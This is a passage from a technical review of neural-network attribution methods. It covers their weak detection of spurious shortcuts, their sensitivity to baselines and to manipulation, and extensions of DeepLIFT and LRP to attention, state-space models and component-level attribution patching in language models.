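In all these tests, the researchers knew what to look for. A developer who suspects that a network relies on a timestamp does too, but one with no suspicion must notice something odd in the maps and recognise it as a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the two situations separately in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one task, networks estimated children's ages from X-rays of the hand, and the researchers added a hospital tag to all the training images of children before puberty. They also tested a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the experiment with X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs.

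They measured each network's reliance on the tag directly, by adding it to images that the network had put in another class. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the tag's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every planted signal.

For the faulty networks, the maps highlighted the tag when it was present. On the hand X-rays, their SSIM with an ideal map of the tag alone was 0.65 for the plain gradient, 0.67 for Integrated Gradients and 0.81 for Guided Backpropagation. But normal networks, which ignored the tag, also produced maps that resembled the ideal map, with SSIMs of 0.56, 0.46 and 0.61. For the plain gradient on the dog photographs, the SSIM was slightly higher when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it used it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. None of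 the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

People did no better with the maps. In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers and rated how likely they were to recommend a model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a model that relied on the background was 2 with the plain gradient or SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. Some participants recommended it, although most said the maps did not highlight what they expected. Participants firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong.

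The 2022 study had 200 participants, only some of whom were told about possible shortcuts. It compared SmoothGrad with TCAV, a method that tests whether a model responds to a concept the user chooses, and with giving no explanation. The table shows the median ratings on the same scale.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
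| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad lowered participants' median rating of the faulty model by one point, but only to the neutral midpoint of the scale, and warning them about shortcuts did not change it. Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the model.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain information that people cannot see. For each of three artefacts, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a heatmap whether a faulty or a normal network had produced it. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, against 50% for guessing. For images of the affected class,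 it was right at least 84% of the time even when the artefact was absent.

They also criticised the use of SSIM, because in their own simple test random heatmaps scored 0.965 on the measure of known shortcuts and perfect ones scored 1. Their experiment shows that the maps contain a trace of the shortcut. But the classifier learned from networks with that same shortcut, so the experiment does not show that anyone could find a shortcut they had never thought of.

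Analysing many maps together is more promising than inspecting them one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who traced the horse classifier's errors to a source tag, also grouped similar heatmaps to find strategies that a model used repeatedly, without specifying a shortcut in advance. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attribution over a whole dataset, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of different models. According to *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), pooling maps by position assumes that the shortcut contributes in the same place in every image. This suits a hospital tag in a fixed corner, but not an object whose position varies. The 2025 method also compares the model with one trained to predict a particular shortcut or sensitive attribute, so the user must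 already suspect one.

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a particular feature can often test this directly by adding or removing the feature, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they added the tag to images to decide which networks were faulty. Attribution scores would be most valuable when nobody knows which feature to test, but the evidence for them is weakest in those cases.

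## How much do the scores depend on the baseline and on small changes?

The choice of baseline alone can cause an important feature to be missed. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients multiply by a feature's difference from its baseline value, so a feature that equals that value scores zero, however much it affects the network's output.

### Black pixels and a black baseline

Suppose a model rates two-pixel photographs of skin for melanoma. Its output is $2 - x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightness of each pixel from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so darker pixels raise the output. In one photograph, the first pixel lies in a black lesion, with $x_1 = 0$, and the second shows healthy skin, with $x_2 = 0.8$. The output is 1.2.

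| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of the lesion pixel | Score of the skin pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The lesion gets no credit with the black baseline, although its darkness accounts for most of the output. The model is linear, so occlusion and the Shapley value give the same scores. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) advises against a black baseline for skin cancer for this reason. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the same effect in a photograph of a killer whale, where Integrated Gradients leaves out the black parts. A baseline of any other single colour likewise gives no credit to pixels of that colour.

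Ancona and colleagues point out that a baseline has to be a valid input. If the baseline is black, a missing pixel therefore looks the same as one that really is black.

An all-zeros baseline can be black or white, depending on how the pixels are coded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers that make identical predictions, one for pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other for pixels coded from −1 to 0. Integrated Gradients gave them the same map when the baseline was a black image, but different maps when it was all zeros. In the second coding, zero is white, so the white strokes of the digit match the baseline and score zero. Captum uses zeros by default, so it is worth checking what zero represents in the network's input before accepting that baseline.

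### What each baseline compares with

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The usual choices answer different questions.

| Baseline | Question the scores answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros or a black image | What does the input add to a blank one? | Black features score zero |
| Blurred copy | What does the fine detail add? | Pixels that resemble their neighbours score close to zero |
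| Uniform noise | What does the picture add to random pixels? | Some pixels match the noise by chance |
| Dataset average | How does this input differ from the average one? | The average may resemble no real input |
| Shuffled copies of a DNA sequence | What does the order of the letters add? | The total leaves out effects of the overall mix of letters |
| Many real examples, averaged | Why does the output differ from the average output? | The scores depend on the examples, and each one adds computation |

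Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that carries no signal. A near-zero output doesn't guarantee this, because an adversarially constructed image can also produce one, and its peculiarities would then appear in the attribution map. Black and noisy images come closer, but both are unlike anything in the training data. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that averaging over several noise baselines makes the maps cleaner but doesn't fix this mismatch with the training data.

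Some attempts to avoid the zero scores cause other problems. One baseline replaces each pixel with black or white, whichever is farther from its value. No pixel can match this baseline, but it still contains much of the original picture. It also makes the scores jump. If the output is the brightness $x$, raising a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 switches its baseline from white to black and its score from −0.51 to +0.51. Another method creates many baselines by adding random noise to the image, then averages the scores. In a linear model the noise averages out, so every score tends to zero.

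The most popular remedy is to average the scores over baselines drawn from real examples, as Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP do. In a linear model, this gives the same scores as using the average baseline, so a feature at its average value still scores zero. In a nonlinear model, such a feature can get a nonzero score. For $x^2$ at $x = 0$, the baselines −1 and 1 each give a score of −1, while their average, 0, gives a score of 0. The claim in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) that averaging no longer forces any particular pixel value to be unimportant is therefore only partly true.

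For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results both with the background frequencies of the letters as the baseline and with averages over shuffled copies of each sequence. The two choices can give different scores. If a network only counts the letter G, every shuffled copy has the same output as the original, so the scores add up to zero. With background frequencies, a sequence rich in G gets a positive total. Shuffling suits a search for motifs because it breaks them up but keeps the mix of letters the same.

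Often there is no natural choice of baseline. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) groups inputs by their attribution scores to find patterns across a dataset. On synthetic data, DeepLIFT's feature importances and the resulting groups varied greatly with the baseline.

### Nearly identical images with different maps

Even with a fixed baseline, two images that look the same can get different maps. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule on 512 ImageNet photographs that their network had classified correctly. They moved every pixel value up or down at random by 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. The labels stayed the same, but for all three methods, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 top-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

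The figure overstates the visible change, because a high score that moves to the next pixel counts as a loss. Random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely unchanged. Ghorbani and colleagues changed the maps far more by adjusting the pixels step by step, in the direction that altered the map most, while keeping the label fixed. In a photograph of a trailer truck, this moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

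Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the new map in advance. They searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the map, $h^t$ the target map, $g$ the network's output and $\gamma$ a weight. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second holds the output in place. A photograph of a dog could thus get the map of a cat, and another map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". It worked for all six methods they tried, including Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and a version of LRP. The output typically changed by about a thousandth. They did not try DeepLIFT.

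Dombrowski and colleagues explain this by the shape of the surface formed by all inputs with the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to that surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it turns the gradient a long way and leaves the output alone. The network for the minimum of two numbers has the sharpest possible bend. The inputs with output 2 form an L with its corner at $(2, 2)$, and these two points lie on either side of the corner:

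| Input | Output | Gradient | DeepLIFT, Rescale | DeepLIFT, RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.01, 2) | 2 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| (2, 2.01) | 2 | 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Every ReLU can add a bend like this. The bends are easy to reach when there are many inputs, because tiny changes add up. If a unit has $d$ weights of size $1/\sqrt{d}$, so that their squares sum to 1, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the unit's sum by $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$. For the 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224 photograph, that is 388 times the change in any one value.

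### When a changed map is right

A map that changes may still be accurate, because the network's response may have changed too. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves say that the gradient correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both images, and that the network is fragile. The table supports this, since a slight change to the first input has no effect at $(2.01, 2)$ and a slight change to the second has no effect at $(2, 2.01)$.

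This defence works less well for DeepLIFT. Its scores are meant to show how the inputs changed the output from 0 to 2, and this happens in almost the same way for both points. The Shapley values stay at 1 and 1. The jump in the Rescale scores therefore comes from the rule, and the Integrated Gradients scores show the same jump.

In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) call for maps that stay the same under small input changes that don't affect the decision, but change when an attack alters the decision. This is reasonable for a global attribution, at least if the contributions have not shifted. It is too strict for the plain gradient, since sensitivities can differ considerably even when the decision is the same.

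### What smoothing gains and loses

Dombrowski and colleagues propose rounding off the bends. They replace each ReLU by the softplus function when they compute the explanation, and leave the network's predictions as they are:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr)$$

Softplus is close to a ReLU when $\beta$ is large and curves gently when $\beta$ is small. In a softplus network, the gradient, scaled to length 1, provably changes by at most $\beta C$ times the distance travelled along the surface, where $C$ depends on the weights. A ReLU corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, so the bound places no limit on how much the scaled gradient can change in a ReLU network.

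Setting $\beta$ to around 1 roughly restored the original maps of the manipulated images. The smoothed maps were also harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them directly. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needs 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image, while softplus needs one forward and one backward pass.

However, the smoothed map explains a different function from the real network. In the minimum network with $\beta = 1$, the derivatives at $(2.01, 2)$ are both about 0.50, and they hardly change on the other side of the corner. At $(3, 2)$ they are 0.27 and 0.73, although a small change to the first input has no effect on the real network there. Averaging over noise has the same drawback, which matters if the user wants to know about this exact input rather than inputs like it.

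### Measuring stability

A poor stability score can easily result from the network's behaviour rather than a flaw in the attribution method. If a badly trained network reacts strongly to slight noise, an accurate map will change too. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (*Rethinking Robustness*, 2025) try to separate the two causes by comparing maps only between images with similar logits as well as similar pixels. For each test image, they train a generator to produce such images, then average the distance between the generated images' maps and the test image's map.

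One study tested eight methods, including DeepLIFT, on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, using one well-trained and one badly trained network for each dataset. The study's own measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks. On the small photographs, an older measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the badly trained one. The study draws no separate conclusion about DeepLIFT.

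The stable ranking is encouraging, but the separation looks incomplete. Kiourti and colleagues let the logits differ by up to 5, which can change the odds of a class almost 150-fold. Inputs with equal outputs can also have different responses. The points $(2.01, 2)$ and $(2, 2.01)$ have the same output, but the gradient correctly changes between them, and the measure would penalize it for that change.

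SmoothGrad came second for stability in these tests but last for fidelity. Fidelity here is the correlation between the total score of a random group of features and the effect of removing that group. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less stable but had higher fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues wonder whether there is a trade-off between stability and fidelity. There may be, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, because a removal test puts any local attribution at a disadvantage.

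Sengupta and colleagues turned their reliability axioms into an index in February 2026. They apply a small change many times, average the distance $\Delta$ between the old and new scores, and report $1/(1 + \Delta)$, so 1 means no change at all. Converted from their published distances, DeepLIFT's results are:

| Data | Noise in the input | Next time step | Another training checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
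| Brain recordings | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Movement sensors | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Electricity demand in Norway | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Integrated Gradients also got 0.50 under noise on all three datasets. In a small simulated model with known causes, by contrast, DeepLIFT got 0.98.

I would not rely on the values in the table, because some of the published distances look wrong. One of SHAP's average distances is negative, which is impossible. On the Norwegian data, random scores changed far less from one time step to the next than DeepLIFT's did.

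The index also gives a perfect score of 1 to a constant explanation, which contains no information, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge. When they used explanations to choose features for a simple forecasting model, the features chosen by the constant explanation accounted for none of the variation in the data. Those chosen by gradient times input accounted for 87%, although its index across time steps was only 0.21.

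### Adding the same function to every logit

Altering the network can also change the maps, even when the images stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of $g$. The probabilities stay the same for every input because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Since $g$ can be any function, the map of a logit's gradient can be changed arbitrarily without affecting the probabilities.

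Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a standard image network. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps of the logits then highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was a football or a maze. Maps of the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the addition, because the addition does not affect the training loss. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) adds that two ordinary training runs could produce networks that differ in this way by accident.

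DeepLIFT's softmax adjustment, which subtracts the mean contribution over all classes, removes this shift if $g$ enters through its own branch, as in the VGG19 example. The same subtraction works for the gradient and Integrated Gradients no matter how $g$ enters the network. It isn't guaranteed to work for DeepLIFT if $g$ is merged into the existing hidden units, because DeepLIFT's scores depend on how the network implements the function.

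The mean also gives every class equal weight, including classes the network has ruled out. Suppose the logits for dog, cat and horse are 5, 4 and −50, and we add $9x$ to the horse logit, where $x$ rises from 0 at the baseline to 1. The probability of "horse" stays practically zero. But the mean contribution of $x$ rises by 3, so its adjusted score for "dog" falls by 3. The gradient of the log-probability avoids this by weighting each class by its probability $P_k$:

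$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

But it shrinks towards zero when the network is nearly certain. Explaining the difference between the dog and cat logits avoids both problems, if the user wants to know why the network scored one class above the other.

Occlusion has the same problem if it records a logit, because $g$ changes when the input does. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend recording probabilities or accuracy in removal tests.

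Logit gradients usually look sensible even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and the gradients reflect this model. When they trained a network to improve this model, the gradients became better at finding pixels whose removal did little harm to accuracy, but the network's own accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. The improvement in the gradients supports their explanation, though it does not settle why ordinary training should produce sensible gradients.

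### Changes that subtraction cannot remove

Altering a single logit can be almost as hard to notice. Adding $0.001 \sin\bigl(10{,}000\,(x_1 - x_2)\bigr)$ to the logit for "dog" changes that logit by at most 0.001. But at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, it changes the scores of the two features by 10 and −10 under both Integrated Gradients and Rescale. Checking completeness doesn't reveal this, because the two changes cancel, and subtracting the mean over classes shrinks the changes without removing them. Occlusion and the Shapley value are computed from outputs, not slopes, so their scores change by at most 0.002.

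They lose that protection if the altered model only has to match the original on realistic data. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that one can keep a model's outputs on such data and freely choose its derivatives in directions that lead away from the data. Suppose a lender's model computes $10x_1$, where $x_1$ records ethnicity, and another feature $x_2$, the applicant's district, always equals $x_1$ in the data. The lender can replace the model with $10x_2$ without changing any real decision. Every method in this report then assigns the whole score to district instead of ethnicity. The new scores are correct, since the new model uses the district, but an auditor can't tell from them that the district stands in for ethnicity.

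## Does it still work in networks with gates and attention?

DeepLIFT's Linear rule covers sums with fixed weights, and its Rescale rule covers functions of one input. Neither rule applies when a network multiplies two activations that both change with the input, as many networks do. An LSTM controls its memory by multiplying activations by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes from the text. In a transformer's attention layers, each word receives a sum of vectors from the other words, each multiplied by an attention weight that also depends on the words.

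### Counting the interaction twice

Suppose a unit computes $y = ab$, and its factors move away from their baseline values $a^0$ and $b^0$ by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$. The change in the product has three parts:

$$\Delta y = b^0 \Delta a + a^0 \Delta b + \Delta a\, \Delta b$$

The term $b^0 \Delta a$ clearly belongs to $a$, and $a^0 \Delta b$ to $b$. The term $\Delta a\, \Delta b$ is there only because both factors changed. An ordinary backward pass uses the derivatives at the actual input, which are $b$ with respect to $a$ and $a$ with respect to $b$. The resulting contributions, $b\,\Delta a$ and $a\,\Delta b$, both include $\Delta a\, \Delta b$, so they add up to $\Delta y + \Delta a\, \Delta b$ instead of $\Delta y$.

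Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_2)$. When the input changes from a baseline of $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 1)$, the first factor rises from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so the output rises from 0 to 2. The Rescale multipliers of the two ReLUs are 2/3 and 1. If the product passes back its ordinary derivatives, 1 and 2, then $x_1$ scores $3 \times 2/3 \times 1 = 2$ and $x_2$ scores $1 \times 1 \times 2 = 2$. The scores add up to 4, twice the actual change in the output.

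Integrated Gradients follows the points $(3\alpha, \alpha)$. The output stays at zero until $\alpha = 1/3$, and after that the derivatives are $\alpha$ for $x_1$ and $3\alpha - 1$ for $x_2$. Their integrals are 4/9 and 2/3. Multiplying these by the input changes, 3 and 1, gives scores of 4/3 and 2/3.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, ordinary derivatives for the product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
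| Integrated Gradients | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, interaction split in half | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The error also matters in practice. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT failed to produce meaningful results on an LSTM that classified film reviews, and they advise against using this form of the method in networks that multiply activations.

### Splitting a product among its factors

The last row of the table shows the simplest repair, which gives each factor half of the interaction. The multipliers become

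$$m_a = b^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta b, \qquad m_b = a^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a$$

In the example they are ½ and 1, so each input scores 1. The rule restores completeness, and its shares are the Shapley values of the two factors.

When three factors are multiplied, their scores depend on how the program groups them. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all rise from 0 to 1, a program that computes $(ab)c$ gives 1/2 to $c$ and 1/4 each to $a$ and $b$. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) avoids this by handling the three factors together. Its rule splits each two-way interaction equally between the two factors involved, and the three-way interaction equally among all three. Each factor in the example then scores 1/3, which is also its average score over the three possible groupings.

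### Rules for attention and normalisation

Another fix is to treat one factor of a product as a fixed weight. The product then becomes a weighted sum, and the other factor gets all the credit. Relevance patching, a version of LRP for language models, treats attention weights this way.

Treating attention weights as fixed is convenient, but it gives no credit to words that affect the output only by changing those weights. Suppose an attention layer gives weight $p$ to a word with value 1 and the remaining weight to a word with value 0, so the output is $p$. A third word raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9. Removing that word would lower the output by 0.8, but it scores zero if the attention weights are held fixed.

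AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) also passes credit through the attention weights. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules alongside those of several related methods. AttnLRP halves the derivatives wherever an attention layer multiplies two activations. LRP divides up the output rather than a change from a baseline, so for a single product, halving is the same as the symmetric rule with both factors at zero in the baseline.

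AttnLRP keeps the ordinary derivative of the softmax that computes the attention weights, which can bring back the saturation problem. If there are two words and one has a weight of 0.99, the slope of that weight is only $0.99 \times 0.01 \approx 0.01$. GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, flattens the softmax during the backward pass by halving its input scores, which raises the slope in this example to about 0.04.

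Normalisation layers cause a different problem. They subtract the mean of a layer's activations and divide by their spread, so doubling all the activations changes nothing. With only two activations, the result is $(1, -1)$ whenever the first is larger, so its gradient is zero and gradient times input gives both activations a score of zero. LRP methods usually avoid this by treating the spread as a constant. For activations of 3 and 1, the mean is 2 and the spread is 1, so the first result is $(x_1 - x_2)/2$ and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the first result, 1, as they should.

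LRP passes a unit's relevance unchanged through the activation functions between these layers. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of LRP for transformers left this rule out and used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks.

All these rules change only the local derivatives, so one backward pass is still enough. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies them to networks that forecast time series. It runs the altered backward pass, multiplies the result by the input, and averages the absolute scores over many inputs to estimate how much each variable matters.

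### MambaLIFT

MambaLIFT extends DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image classifier that uses a state-space model instead of attention. A state-space model reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory, called the state, from one step to the next. VMamba turns a picture into four sequences by scanning it in four directions. At step $t$ it computes

$$h_t = e^{\tau_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \tau_t B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D u_t$$

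where $u_t$ is the feature at that position, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. $A$ and $D$ are fixed after training, but the network computes $\tau_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the picture, and these determine what enters the memory, how long it stays and what the network reads out.

Kakati and Puhan apply the two-factor rule to $e^{\tau_t A} h_{t-1}$ and $C_t h_t$, the three-factor rule to $\tau_t B_t u_t$, and the Rescale rule to functions of one input, such as the exponential. When a value is used in several places, as $\tau_t$ is, they add up its multipliers. They also split the products in normalisation layers instead of treating the spread as constant. The older MambaLRP treats $\tau_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants, so these receive no attribution.

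The interactions are too large to ignore. When Kakati and Puhan dropped them from the three-factor product, the scores added up to −0.7% of the change in the logit. With the full rules, the sum matched the change to about one part in ten million.

They compared the methods on two sizes of VMamba, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs that they had not used to tune any settings. They replaced pixels with the average colour, once starting from the highest-ranked and once from the lowest-ranked, and measured the area between the two logit curves, where a larger area is better.

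| Method | VMamba-T (small) | VMamba-B (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Integrated Gradients, average-colour baseline | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients, four noise baselines | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT, four noise baselines | 4.16 | 3.81 |

MambaLIFT performed much better than Integrated Gradients, even when both used the same baselines, and slightly better than MambaLRP. When blurred pixels replaced the average colour, MambaLIFT still outperformed Integrated Gradients but performed only about as well as MambaLRP.

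The rules for products don't explain most of this success. For convolutions, both MambaLIFT and MambaLRP use an LRP rule that gives extra weight to contributions in the direction of a unit's total change. On the images used for tuning, MambaLIFT scored 4.10 with that extra weight and 2.79 without it, which is not far above the 2.52 of Integrated Gradients. MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP seems to come from the noise baselines, because with an average-colour baseline its best score was 3.83, against 3.85 for MambaLRP. In other networks, rules that favour contributions of one sign have made maps insensitive to the last layers, so the weight test is worth running on MambaLIFT.

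The current implementation of MambaLIFT also lacks DeepLIFT's speed. On one graphics card, an explanation of VMamba-T with a single baseline took 2.17 seconds, about 180 times as long as a forward pass. Integrated Gradients with 30 steps took 0.19 seconds, and MambaLRP took 0.06. Kakati and Puhan attribute the extra time mainly to high-precision arithmetic and to separate backward passes for each baseline, so a better implementation could be much faster.

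They also planted four programming errors to test their checks. One error, a wrong derivative for units whose input had not changed, did not break completeness because those units contribute nothing to the total. They found it only when they moved the baseline very close to the input and compared the multipliers with the true gradient.

The scores can also be split by mechanism, such as the part of the logit that passes through the state's memory. With noise baselines, memory was credited with 30% of the change in the logit. But when Kakati and Puhan stopped the picture's effect on the state from carrying over between steps, the logit rose by 29% of that change. For individual blocks of the network, the rank correlation between a mechanism's score and the effect of resetting it to its baseline value was 0.29 for the content entering the state and −0.11 for memory. So a complete set of scores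 divides up the total without predicting the effect of switching a part off.

### Scoring a model's internal parts

Researchers who study language models often want that prediction so they can find out which internal components, like attention heads, produce an answer. They can test this directly with activation patching, which uses two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They run the model on both, copy one component's activation from the Italy run into the France run, and measure how far the logit for "Paris" falls relative to the logit for "Rome". This takes a forward pass for every component.

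A backward pass can stop at any layer, so it can score internal components as easily as pixels. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) did this with LRP to measure the relevance of a transformer's attention heads. Attribution patching uses the gradient to approximate activation patching. If a component's activation is $h(b)$ on the original prompt and $h(s)$ on the other one, and $\ell$ is the difference between the two logits, its score is

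$$\bigl(h(b) - h(s)\bigr) \cdot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}$$

with the derivative taken on the original prompt. This is gradient times input, with the other prompt as the baseline. One backward pass gives the scores of all components at once. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, swapping components one by one took between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes per task, whereas attribution patching took 100 to 1,000 backward passes, one for each pair of prompts.

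The approximation fails under saturation, just as gradient times input does for pixels. In the saturating example $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - h)$, suppose $h$ is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the other. Swapping in the other prompt's value lowers the output by 1, but attribution patching predicts no effect because the gradient at $h = 2$ is zero. With the gradient from the other prompt, it would predict a drop of 2.

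### How accurate is attribution patching?

Arora and colleagues compared many such methods in September 2026 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which combines four language models with tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The methods ranked attention heads, the input, and whole MLP blocks, the layers of units between the attention layers. The test keeps the activations of the $k$ highest-ranked components and replaces those of all the others with activations from the other prompt.

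The benchmark's measure, CPR, is the area under a curve of how much of the logit difference remains as $k$ grows. Large sets of components dominate it, and it can exceed 1 because a partial model sometimes has a larger logit difference than the full one. Arora and colleagues added a measure called compactness, which records how often the model still gives the original answer the higher logit and puts more weight on small sets.

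A random ranking gets about 0.25 on CPR, because its curve rises only once the set contains more than half the components. By the same reasoning, it gets about 0.05 on compactness, and random rankings scored 0.02 to 0.06 on a related set of tasks. The table gives averages over 12 model-task pairs.

| Method | Backward passes per pair of prompts | Compactness | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
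| Relevance patching | 1 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 0.43 | 1.32 |
| Integrated Gradients, 5 steps | 5 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 10 | 0.47 | 1.30 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 1 | 0.48 | 2.06 |

Gradient times input was hardly better than chance on seven of the 12 pairings, with a compactness of 0.05 or 0.06. AttnLRP did almost as well as ten-step Integrated Gradients with a tenth of the backward passes, so good rules for products can replace most of the averaging. Integrated Gradients did no better with 30 steps than with ten.

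Relevance patching differs from AttnLRP mainly in treating attention weights as constants, and it did much worse. Arora and colleagues also tried a softmax rule that preserves the total relevance, but its compactness was only 0.14, so making the scores add up was not enough to get good results.

The poor average for gradient times input needs qualifying, because the implementation seems to matter a great deal. The paper treats attribution patching as another name for this method, but it also lists separate results under that name, with a compactness between 0.28 and 0.50 on the pairings those results cover.

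Component size also matters. When Arora and colleagues scored single MLP units in Llama 3.1 8B instead of whole blocks, the compactness of gradient times input was about 0.6 on four grammar tasks and between 0.27 and 0.38 on four arithmetic tasks, where chance was 0.02 to 0.03. Swapping one unit is a much smaller change than swapping a block, so a gradient is more likely to predict its effect.

The better of two versions of activation patching had a compactness of 0.41, lower than that of ten-step Integrated Gradients. Activation patching measures the effect of each swap exactly, but it swaps only one component at a time, so it misses components that can substitute for each other, as occlusion does with pixels.

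Matryoshka Attribution, the paper's own method, learns a ranking of components directly. Each training step picks a random $k$, partly swaps the components outside the top $k$, and adjusts the scores to preserve the answer. The first step with plain gradient descent gives, in expectation, a weighted form of Integrated Gradients, shifted so that the scores average zero. Further training improved CPR much more than compactness. The method trains on nearly the same task that the test measures, as does Ra-NEM, which learns a ranking of pixels.

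### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than single units. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether attribution scores predict what such features do.

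They used GPT-2 Small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained two small classifiers, or probes, on sentences from film reviews to predict sentiment from the features. One probe was linear and the other had a single hidden layer. They averaged each feature's attribution score for the probe's output over 2,000 sentences. Then they increased 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful". The table gives the rank correlations between scores and effects.

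| Probe and score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × difference (identical) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear: the probe's weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Hidden layer: DeepSHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Hidden layer: Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Hidden layer: gradient × difference | 0.20 | −0.03 |

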